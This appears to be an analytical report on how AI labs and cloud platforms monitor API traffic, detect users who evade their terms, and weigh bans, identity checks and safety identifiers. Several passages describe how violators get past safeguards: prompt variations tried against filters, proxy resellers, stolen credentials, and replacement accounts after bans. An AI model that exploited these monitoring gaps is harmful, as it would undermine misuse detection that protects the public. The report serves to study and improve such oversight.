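Anthropic also sells Claude through versions of the Amazon and Google platforms that Anthropic runs itself. Anthropic's *API and data retention* treats these like its own API, so you can't tell who can see the traffic just from which cloud company bills the customer.

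The API figure comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, which also allows Anthropic to keep data longer if it needs to enforce the usage policy. Some API customers have a zero data retention agreement, which Anthropic must approve separately for each organisation and doesn't offer on consumer plans.

When an account has zero data retention, Anthropic says it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and if its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years. But the text of sessions that seemed harmless at the time is gone. If the Moscow procurement manager had used such an account, a classifier might have flagged the briefings on getting round trade controls, but Anthropic would no longer have had the routine supplier searches to connect with them.

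Anthropic requires conversations with its Covered Models, which include every version of Fable and Mythos so far, to be stored for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by explaining that someone may try hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards, and that state espionage may be detectable only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as when an automated system flags one, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they do.

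OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its API. It normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have their prompts and answers left out of these logs. Those customers are then responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies, so OpenAI relies more on their promise when it has less evidence of whether they are keeping it. OpenAI can withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

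### Who monitors the clouds

On Bedrock, AWS looks for violations of its own terms and of the model makers' terms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the company keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, runs automated checks on it and may have its staff review what the checks flag. AWS doesn't share the stored traffic with Anthropic. For older Claude models, the document lists no comparable storage, except for possible images of child sexual abuse, so a pattern spread over several weeks would be hard for anyone to find.

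AWS has changed its approach since Fable came out. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for possible human review. The later arrangement gives customers more privacy from Anthropic, but Anthropic can't compare a suspicious Bedrock account with accounts on its own API. If a violator used both, each company would have only part of the evidence unless they shared what they found.

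It is less clear whether Anthropic receives logs from Google's platform, because the two companies' documents appear to conflict. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that Google keeps logs of all traffic to Fable and Mythos for up to 30 days, and that both Google and the model's maker run automated checks on them. It also says that customers must share their data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and a separate Google Cloud guide says that the logs reach Anthropic in real time once a customer turns sharing on. Anthropic, however, says that data from Covered Models on Google's platform stays in Google's environment. One of the companies may not have updated its documentation, or the rules may differ between versions of Fable.

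On Microsoft's Foundry platform, who monitors for abuse depends on the model. Microsoft monitors OpenAI's models itself, using software to look for recurring signs of abuse, other AI models to review samples, and human reviewers where necessary. Microsoft says OpenAI does not have access to prompts and answers. For Claude, Microsoft's announcement says that Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) noted that Anthropic's safety team may review flagged content even when a customer chooses the version hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A consultant said this was why a big Dutch bank didn't allow Claude through Foundry.

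The bank's objection shows why labs and cloud companies make exceptions. By default, Google doesn't log suspicious prompts to its ordinary models if the customer has a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off storage and human review, although automated checks may continue.

Exempting established companies makes sense if, as Klyman expected, they are less likely to break the rules deliberately. But the exemption also covers anyone who steals one of their keys. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has found involved credentials stolen from large customers, and that such misuse is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

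### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Labs have tried to reduce this conflict by having software look for patterns and showing people as little of the text as possible. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio in 2024 to study how people use Claude. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Analysts see descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that produced spam to push websites up in search results. The coordination between accounts broke the usage policy even though no single conversation did.

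Clio can't find patterns in conversations that Anthropic has already discarded. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a system for customers who don't want it to hold their data. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, while Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. The system sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees don't need to read the data.

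A system that sends warnings to the company should work well when a thief or a rogue employee is misusing the company's account, because the company wants to stop them. It would work much less well if the company itself were breaking the terms, since the warning would go to the people responsible. Anthropic offers the system only to organisations it considers eligible, which reduces this risk but makes the initial choice of customers more important.

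Anthropic is introducing the system in stages. For now, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention in their internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company can withdraw this arrangement if customers misuse it. Real-time classifiers still run on these customers' traffic, but Anthropic does not keep the 30-day record that it introduced to find slower forms of misuse.

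OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, differs in who gets the warning. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across related exchanges, then sends the customer the full alert and OpenAI only the category and severity of the suspected risk. OpenAI can then decide whether to act, even if the customer would rather ignore the problem. When OpenAI previewed the system in August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. That difference has narrowed since Anthropic announced its own system.

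Because of this privacy, OpenAI may have to judge a customer from a label. A reviewer who could read the exchange might see at once that a supposed cyberattack was an authorised test, but under OpenAI's system the customer has to clear this up by choosing to share the relevant material. Anthropic's customers similarly told the company that it still helps to have their own staff review flags, because they can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms.

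### Why accurate detectors still flag honest customers

False alarms are a serious problem because most customers are probably not evading the terms. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 10 million accounts and 0.5% of them, or 50,000, are evading the terms. Its detector catches 95% of the evaders and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else.

The detector flags 47,500 evaders and 49,750 of the 9.95 million honest accounts. Only 49% of the 97,250 flagged accounts are evading, so a lab that banned them all would ban more honest customers than evaders.

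Catching more evaders would barely raise the share of flags that are right. Even if the detector caught all 50,000, only half its flags would be right. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the lab cut the share of honest accounts that are flagged from 0.5% to 0.05%, the detector would flag 4,975 of them instead of 49,750, and about 91% of its flags would be right.

The lab can also get better results from the original detector by using it on groups of accounts with suspicious connections. Suppose investigators find 1,000 accounts that share payment methods and infrastructure, and half of them are evading. The detector would flag 475 evaders and only two or three honest customers, so more than 99% of its flags would be right. A flag that is weak evidence against an isolated account can therefore be strong evidence against an account in such a group. This calculation assumes that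 honest accounts in the group are no more likely than others to trigger the detector, which may be false if they all belong to one heavily automated business.

### Warnings, checks and bans

Because so many flags are doubtful, it makes sense for a lab to start with a milder step than a ban, such as the warnings and limits in Anthropic's usage policy. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, they can also require the user to verify their identity. Anthropic bans users who fail this check.

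An identity check makes a large difference in the illustrative example. Suppose the lab asks all 97,250 flagged customers to verify themselves, and 95% of the honest ones pass but 80% of the evaders fail or don't try. The lab would then ban 38,000 evaders and about 2,500 honest customers, so about 94% of its bans would be right, compared with 49% without the check. But 9,500 of the flagged evaders would keep their accounts, and more than 47,000 honest people would have had to prove who they were.

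The 2,500 honest customers who lost their accounts might include people without suitable documents and people who missed the message. Their number is tiny compared with 10 million, but a small business that depends on the API could find that its product suddenly stops working. A lab therefore needs an appeals process even if it is confident in its detector.

Cloud companies also tend to contact the customer before taking action. AWS emails customers to ask how they are using Bedrock, and may suspend access if they don't reply. Google's staff may contact a customer for clarification. If a Microsoft customer has switched off human review and the automated checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to switch human review back on. These steps suit known businesses, which usually have someone to answer the email and a reason to keep the account.

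Questions are less suitable for a proxy operator, who loses little by ignoring them and learns that the account is under suspicion. A lab therefore has reason to question an isolated customer whose use looks odd, but to act against all of a proxy network's accounts at once when it has strong evidence linking them.

A lab can correctly detect evasion and still learn little about harm. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have had harmful uses. Anthropic says researchers connected with such states routinely evade its access controls. It can enforce its regional rules against all of them, but it has to read the work, or find someone who can, to know which projects are dangerous.

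## How often does evasion happen?

No public figure exists for the share of AI accounts or requests that evade the labs' terms. Labs publish some counts of what they caught, and outside researchers have counted the resellers and software they could find in the open. The existing numbers measure different things, and most are easy to mistake for a rate.

### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That is nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. The first figure in the series was 1.1 million, for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the next was 690,000.

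| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The last column shows reversals divided by appeals. It is approximate because Anthropic rounds its figures and may have received some appeals in one period and decided them in a later one.

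One possible cause of the jump in 2026 is that Claude had many more users, and so more people to ban. Anthropic doesn't publish its number of users, so we can't check this. EU law requires it to report on its monthly users there, but Anthropic said only that the average for the six months to October 2025 was "well below" 45 million, the threshold for stricter rules. Growth probably doesn't explain the whole jump, since bans fell by 37% in early 2025, when Anthropic was presumably gaining users.

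Fake sign-ups could explain a large part of the rise. If a proxy service ran 20,000 accounts at a time, as one network did, and replaced them all each week after Anthropic banned them, it would account for 520,000 bans in half a year. Twenty-two such services would account for all 11.4 million. Real operators probably lose their accounts less regularly, but a small number of persistent evaders could produce millions of bans.

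Anthropic may also have become better at detecting violations, or stricter about them. In its reports for 2024 and early 2025, it named only the usage policy as a reason for bans. Starting with the report for late 2025, it has also named its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. It may be counting more kinds of ban, or only describing them more fully. The wording changed one report before the big jump, so this change can't explain the jump by itself.

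Anthropic reversed 42,000 decisions on appeal in early 2026. If it had simply met more evaders and judged them as accurately as before, about 3% of appeals should still have succeeded, which would have meant 13,000 reversals. Anthropic may have broadened its enforcement and caught more honest customers. But it may also have started to judge appeals more generously, or made one large mistake and corrected it.

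The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans, but it is hard to say how many bans were wrong because most banned users never appealed. If Anthropic had wrongly banned those users as often as the ones who did appeal, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably lower, because someone who has done nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a proxy operator with thousands of spare accounts.

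An 11% success rate isn't high for an online service. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms in the EU overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years. But many of those decisions concerned single posts, which platforms may reconsider more readily than banned accounts.

Even an accurate ban total would not measure evasion. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so a marketing firm that wrote fake reviews under its own name counts the same as a throwaway account in a proxy network. The total also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, and it doesn't reflect how much the banned accounts were used. The three distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February involved 16 million exchanges, but their 24,000 accounts would make up only 0.2% of the bans in early 2026. Many other banned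 accounts may never have sent a request.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI doesn't publish a comparable total. Its *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government requests and child safety, including 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child safety cases in the first half of 2026. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the penalties OpenAI can impose and explains how to appeal, but doesn't give the number of penalties or appeals.

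OpenAI also reports moderation figures under the EU's Digital Services Act, but they count actions rather than accounts. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions, and that OpenAI records warnings as suspensions. Someone who received a warning and kept using ChatGPT could therefore appear in the data as suspended. The services covered include ChatGPT, its search feature and a developer forum, but not the API, which is the channel deployers use.

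Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) has a similar gap, because it covers only certain features of Claude's consumer app. The user numbers don't help much either, because OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives monthly EU users only for ChatGPT's search feature.

Google publishes even less. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may take further steps if they repeat them. There seems to be no published count of people who have lost access to Gemini.

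Ban totals can change because a company changes how it enforces its rules. According to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 ads safety report*, Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025. Google attributed the 2025 drop of more than a third to more precise enforcement, not to a fall in fraud. If that is right, a change in enforcement could move Anthropic's ban total just as far.

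The labs' threat reports can't show how often evasion happens, because they describe only selected cases. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia.

### The 832 cyber accounts

A more systematic Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' techniques. It also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

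Two-thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in, which is harder and was the single best sign of a dangerous attacker. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

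Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about them to identify the techniques used. They were only a subset of the accounts it banned over the period, so 832 doesn't measure how many hackers used Claude or how many Anthropic caught. That is about 0.04% of the 2.14 million accounts Anthropic banned in 2025, but we can't conclude that hacking caused only 0.04% of bans.

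The selection probably also makes the study under-represent the people who are best at evasion. If a proxy service scattered someone's requests over many accounts, each account might contain too little detail to qualify.

It is also a study of violations, and it doesn't report how many of the 832 accounts had false names, stolen payment cards or owners in unsupported countries. It does suggest that how people access a model is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but Guru and colleagues found a similar range of risk scores among people who used only the chat app, only the API or only coding tools. If this holds more widely, a lab could know exactly how much of its traffic came through each channel and still not know where its most dangerous users were.

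Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but their sample can't establish it because its cases were chosen for the quality of their records.

### Shadow APIs in academic research

The closest thing to a rate of evasion comes from outside the labs, from a team based mostly at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked in AI researchers' published code for shadow APIs, which are proxy services that claim to offer a named official model through an API but don't document where their access comes from.

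The researchers began with the papers accepted in 2024 by two large conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these papers, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those projects used a language model through an API. Twenty-one of the 92, or 23%, sent requests to at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses, and repeated the search whenever they found a new service. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review.

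This is a surprisingly high share for people who publish their methods and sign their names. But AI researchers are not typical customers. Most of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers worked in places such as China, where the official models are hard to get. A company in Ohio has much less reason to use an unofficial supplier. The survey also counts a project that sent ten test requests the same as one that sent a million. On the other hand, it misses anyone who removed the address before publishing the code.

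The services were hard to hold to account. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and only one had a valid corporate registration. Four had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results.

### Whether the requests reach the lab

Zhang and colleagues then tested what three of the more popular services were selling. Each service offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. The team sent each endpoint a set of questions and used software to find which known model's answers were most similar to the replies.

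Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but with unusually large differences. When the team tested the software on endpoints whose real model they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. A 3% false-positive rate would explain very few of the 11 mismatches.

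Sales of shadow APIs overstate how much unauthorised traffic the labs receive, because they include requests that resellers answer with a different model. If a customer pays for GPT-5 and the reseller answers with a small Chinese model, the request never reaches OpenAI and so doesn't evade its terms.

But the 45.8% figure exaggerates this effect. Seven of the 11 failures matched another model from the same developer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so those requests may still have reached the lab. Only four matched another company's model, and one of those was sold as a DeepSeek model. Of the 18 endpoints sold as OpenAI or Google models, three (17%) appeared to run another company's model.

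The test covered only three services and no Claude models, so that 17% can't be applied to the whole market. But it does suggest that many customers of shadow APIs get the model they paid for, or something close to it, from the lab whose terms they are evading.

Bad answers don't prove substitution either. On US medical licensing exam questions, Google's own API answered about 84% correctly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the three shadow APIs averaged 37%, even though all three had passed the identity test for that model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money, in which case Google still processed the requests.

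In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested 20 relays that sold access to newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both). They chose questions that the real models usually answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss, then compared each relay's accuracy with the official API's. Seven of the ten low-priced relays differed from the official model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more.

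The gap between the two price groups could still be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues had found no link between a shadow API's price and its loss of accuracy. Some individual results also changed when Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. They flagged six services in both rounds, but seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag.

The method can't identify the model behind a relay, and it can miss a partial substitution. In simulations where a quarter of the answers supposedly from Astra came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, the test raised a flag only 4% of the time. So the 11 unflagged relays may have substituted another model for some requests, and the nine flagged ones may still have sent their traffic to OpenAI or Anthropic. The study also didn't establish which relays lacked permission to resell. It covered only services with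 an English interface that accepted a credit card or PayPal, a different part of the market from the Chinese transfer stations.

Wu and colleagues also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. They couldn't tell whether the relays had added hidden text or inflated the count. If the relays inflated the count, even a reseller's own usage records would overstate the traffic that reached a lab.

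A survey of services that advertise Claude can also undercount evasion. When Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, those customers thought they were using Kimi, so such a survey would have missed them all.

### Counting the tools

In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn the free access that AI apps offer into an unofficial API. Of the 62 underlying AI services whose terms they could read, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, account sharing or redistribution.

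People created 93% of the 513 projects in 2026, including 91 in September alone. Some of this surely reflects rapid growth, but copying a project on GitHub takes seconds, and 90 of the projects shared parts of their development history with another project. Hou and colleagues could follow 199 projects for three months after the month of creation, and more than half of those received no further changes.

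Popularity was very uneven. GitHub users can star a project to show interest, and the median project had one star. The top ten projects held 89% of all the stars, and the most popular had more than 75,000. A star doesn't mean that anyone ran the software, so these figures don't measure how many requests the tools carried. They do suggest that a lab would learn more by studying the top ten projects than the other 503. The study also left out tools that rely only on paid subscriptions, and those tools are behind much of the dispute over Claude.

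### The evidence compared

None of these sources can substitute for the missing rate of evasion, and neither can PIRG's sign-up test, which showed that developer access was easy to get but not how many toymakers abuse it.

| Source | Population | What it counts | Likely error as a measure of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ban totals | Accounts that Anthropic caught | Bans for any reason | Unclear: includes other violations and repeat accounts, but misses undetected evasion |
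| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned cyber accounts with detailed records | Attack techniques and risk | Gives no rate, and probably misses the most careful evaders |
| Anthropic, distillation cases | Campaigns that Anthropic traced to a lab | Exchanges | Too low, since it omits untraced campaigns and all other evasion |
| Zhang and colleagues, code survey | 92 research projects from two conferences | Projects that used a shadow API | Probably too high for ordinary customers |
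| Zhang and colleagues, identity tests | 24 endpoints at three services | Endpoints that matched another model | Gives no rate, but shows that sales overstate evasion |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays, not chosen at random | Relays whose answers differed from the official model's | Gives no rate, and misses close substitutes |
| Hou and colleagues | 513 public software projects | Tools available | Too high if read as active use, but omits private tools and paid plans |

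Together, this evidence suggests that evasion is common enough to sustain a market of resellers and to appear in nearly a quarter of one sample of research projects. Anthropic has also issued millions of bans, though an unknown share of them had nothing to do with evasion. Evaders could still make up well under 1% of a lab's real customers, or considerably more.

### What a lab would have to publish

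The simplest improvement would be to break down the ban total by reason. Anthropic already does something like this for child safety, where it separately counts 12,614 reports from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier for new ones. For bans, it could give separate totals for resale, unsupported regions, fraudulent payment and forbidden uses. It would also need to say how many accounts were active over the same period and how many of the banned accounts had ever sent a request.

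A rate also needs an estimate of what the detectors miss. If a lab knew how accurate its detector was, anyone could correct the number of flagged accounts with a standard formula:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier example, a lab had 10 million accounts and a detector that caught 95% of evaders and wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest customers. The detector flagged 97,250 accounts, or 0.9725%. Subtracting the 0.5% false-positive rate leaves 0.4725%, and dividing that by 94.5% (95% minus 0.5%) gives 0.5%, the true share of evaders.

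This estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the detector actually flagged 0.9% of honest customers, the same 97,250 flags would imply that only 0.08% of accounts were evading. A lab would have to measure its false-alarm rate very precisely for this method to be much use. It could measure the detection rate by opening test accounts that break the terms in known ways and seeing how many its systems find, but that covers only the kinds of evasion its staff have thought of.

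A random sample would be more reliable. Suppose the lab picked 10,000 active accounts at random and had investigators examine each one closely. If they found 50 evaders, the estimate would be 0.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points either way. That margin covers only sampling error. Any evader who fooled the investigators would still count as honest, so the estimate would be a minimum.

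The lab should give the share of requests as well as the share of accounts, because the two can differ greatly. If 0.5% of accounts were evading and each sent 100 times as many requests as an honest account, evaders would send a third of all requests. The share of requests matters more for the risk of distillation. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a few dozen requests, which would barely change either share.

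Each channel would also need its own figures. Anthropic could sample its own app and much of its API, but it stores no requests from Bedrock, so Amazon would have to do the counting there. The API figures would also omit customers with zero data retention, unless they agreed to take part. Sampling a lab's accounts would not reveal whether a clinician reviews the medical advice that a deployer sends out. To find that out, someone would have to pick deployers at random and inspect their products.

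## How much do account bans slow a violator?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System trust reporting*, but the owner of a banned account can lose anything from a few minutes to a day's business. The effect on safety depends on how much time a violator loses to each ban and whether that is enough to make them stop.

### From a blocked answer to a police report

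Labs have several penalties milder than a ban. The mildest affects a single answer. A filter may block it, or OpenAI may hold it back for further checks and send nothing if the answer fails them, as OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains. The user can try again straight away, so this delays them little unless they need a lot of answers. Throttling, one of the measures in Anthropic's usage policy, slows everything an account does without closing it.

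A warning alone does not restrict an account. OpenAI says that it can suspend an account temporarily, and that continued violations after a warning can lead to further restrictions or permanent closure. Customers can ask OpenAI to review any of these decisions. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes similar steps for developers who use Gemini: an email, temporary limits, a temporary suspension and, as a last resort, closure. Google may then also end the developer's access to its other services, so a developer who relies on those services has more to lose.

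A report to the authorities can have consequences that a violator can't undo by opening another account. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material and cases where a child may be at imminent risk of abuse. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

The decision whether to report a violator to the police can matter more than the ban. WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) describes a shooter who killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and a person reviewed it. The company did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI says she evaded the ban with a second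 account.

OpenAI found a second account only after the shooter's name became public, according to a letter from its vice president for global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who came back, and she promised to improve it. She also wrote that OpenAI would have reported the first account to the police under its newer criteria.

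O'Leary didn't disclose what the shooter used the second account for, so we can't tell whether a more effective ban would have changed anything. But the case shows that people can get round a ban without a network of thousands of accounts. OpenAI has since said that when it bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

### Blocking one user instead of a whole organisation

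If the violator is an end user of a deployer's product, closing the deployer's account also cuts off everyone else who uses the product. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the customer's entire account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. It can also put an organisation on hold while its members' individual accounts remain in good standing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that it can be hard to know whether a developer is seeking dangerous biological information or one of its end users is doing so without the developer's knowledge. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safety identifiers, which let a deployer tell its users apart without naming them. They work as follows:

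1. The deployer turns a user's email address or username into a hash, a scrambled string that is always the same for that user but doesn't reveal the original. If the user hasn't logged in, the deployer can send an identifier for the session instead, as OpenAI's *Safety best practices* explains.
2. The deployer attaches this string to each of the user's requests.
3. If OpenAI detects suspicious requests with the same string, it can delay that user's answers while it checks them.
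4. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has violated its policies, it blocks the string and rejects all later requests that carry it.

Other users of the product are unaffected, but OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an individual string, so a mistake could be hard to correct. OpenAI also relies on the deployer to stop the blocked person from signing up again. If they return with a new email address, they get a new string, and OpenAI has no obvious way to recognise them.

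Safety identifiers are optional, but a deployer that omits them could lose access because of one user. Suppose a study app has 10,000 students, and one repeatedly asks for help with a cyberattack. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which cover its models most capable of hacking, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole app if the app hasn't sent identifiers. If the app has sent them, OpenAI may cut off only that student, after a human review and warnings.

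When an organisation sends dangerous requests to GPT-5, OpenAI first returns errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. The delay gives an honest deployer time to find the user responsible. According to the 2025 system card, if a developer repeatedly sends harmful requests about biology, OpenAI will recommend that it use identifiers for its end users and may revoke its access if it refuses.

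The threat of losing all access gives honest deployers a reason to send user identifiers. It does much less to make a dishonest deployer send accurate ones, and OpenAI can't match the identifiers to real people because hashing hides their names. OpenAI does look for signs that a developer is trying to get around its safeguards, and repeated violations can cost the whole organisation its access. But identifiers mainly help when the lab and the deployer are both trying to catch the same person.

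Deployers can also choose to send Anthropic hashed user IDs. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* says that the IDs help the company pinpoint violations.

The same problem arises when a deployer uses a model-routing service such as OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns that if a customer's requests don't include a user identifier, all of those requests share one identity when they reach the model provider. A provider that blocked this identity could cut off all of that customer's users because of one person's violation.

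### Measuring the time a ban costs

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate how much safeguards deter people. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. This one concerns a hypothetical lab whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here means one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

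The lab hires testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how much time they spend getting around its safeguards. It tells each tester when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. It doesn't actually ban them because they would then spend less of their time looking for weaknesses in the filters, and the results would vary more.

A second group of testers estimates that penalty by trying to get past the lab's identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use. Clymer and colleagues say the lab needs to run this test only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems optimistic when people can buy accounts from resellers, because new competition among resellers could make a replacement account much cheaper even if the lab's checks stayed the same.

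The lab then combines the two sets of results using this rule:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

- r is the number of harmful requests that the person has made and had answered.
- Q is the number of such requests they would make per day if the model had no safeguards, so r/Q is the number of days they would need.
- E(r) is the total extra time they spend evading safeguards to get those answers, including time lost to bans. It varies from person to person.
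- p_pre(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days if the model has no safeguards.
- p_post(t) is the same chance if the model has safeguards.

In other words, someone who has obtained r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but with safeguards they reach that point E(r) days later. Some people will give up before then. To estimate the remaining risk, the lab needs to know how long people are willing to continue:

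R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each success. T is the time a person is willing to spend, and f_T(t) describes how common each value of T is. The integral averages the chance of success over people who differ in persistence.

Some people would succeed without AI, so the lab subtracts the risk that would exist anyway:

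R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

uplift = R_post − R_none

The function p_none(t) is the chance of success after t days with no AI assistant. The published formula for R_none has p_pre in its place, apparently by mistake. With p_pre, the lab would subtract the risk from an unprotected model, and the uplift could never be above zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a harmful project needs 100 answers, and the person behind it makes 10 requests a day. On an unprotected model, this would take 10 days. Getting past refusals and filters adds 0.1 day per answer, or another 10 days.

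The lab also bans the account after every 10 answers, so the person needs ten accounts. If each takes 5 days to set up, the accounts add 50 days and the project takes 70 days. If a reseller can supply each one in 0.05 days, a little over an hour, the accounts add half a day and the project takes 20.5 days.

Suppose also that the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. The share who would persist for at least t days is then e^(−t/30). All these numbers are invented for illustration.

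| Safeguards | Days needed | Share who would persist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 72% |
| Refusals and filters, but no bans | 20 | 51% |
| Refusals, filters and bans, with a new account costing 0.05 day | 20.5 | 50% |
| Refusals, filters and bans, with a new account costing 5 days | 70 | 10% |

When accounts are hard to replace, bans reduce the share of violators who persist from 51% to 10%. When a reseller can replace accounts quickly, bans change that share by less than one percentage point, and nearly all the protection comes from refusals and filters. If the project is useless without all 100 answers, the risk R_post is proportional to the share who persist.

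Detecting misuse sooner doesn't help much if violators can replace accounts quickly. Suppose the lab banned accounts after every five answers instead of ten. If each new account took five days to get, the project would take 120 days and only 2% of violators would persist. With accounts from the reseller, it would take 21 days and about 50% would persist. To halve the 51% who persist when bans come after every ten answers, the lab would need each new account to take about two days to get.

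### What the example leaves out

Bans might not slow a real violator so regularly. The example counts the 5 days of work again after each ban, but someone could prepare spare accounts in advance. A person who found one reliable way past the filters would also spend much less than 0.1 day on each later answer. On the other hand, the example leaves out the reseller's price and the chance that the reseller passes requests to a weaker model.

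A lab may also be slower to ban an organisation. If it gave a week's warning, someone there getting 10 answers a day could get 70 more before losing access, unless the filters blocked them.

The exponential distribution is also an assumption made for convenience. It implies that someone who has already spent two months on a project is as likely to continue for another week as someone who has just begun. But failure may discourage people, or the ones who remain may be unusually determined. If a small group would continue for years, making accounts harder to replace would reduce the risk by less than the table shows.

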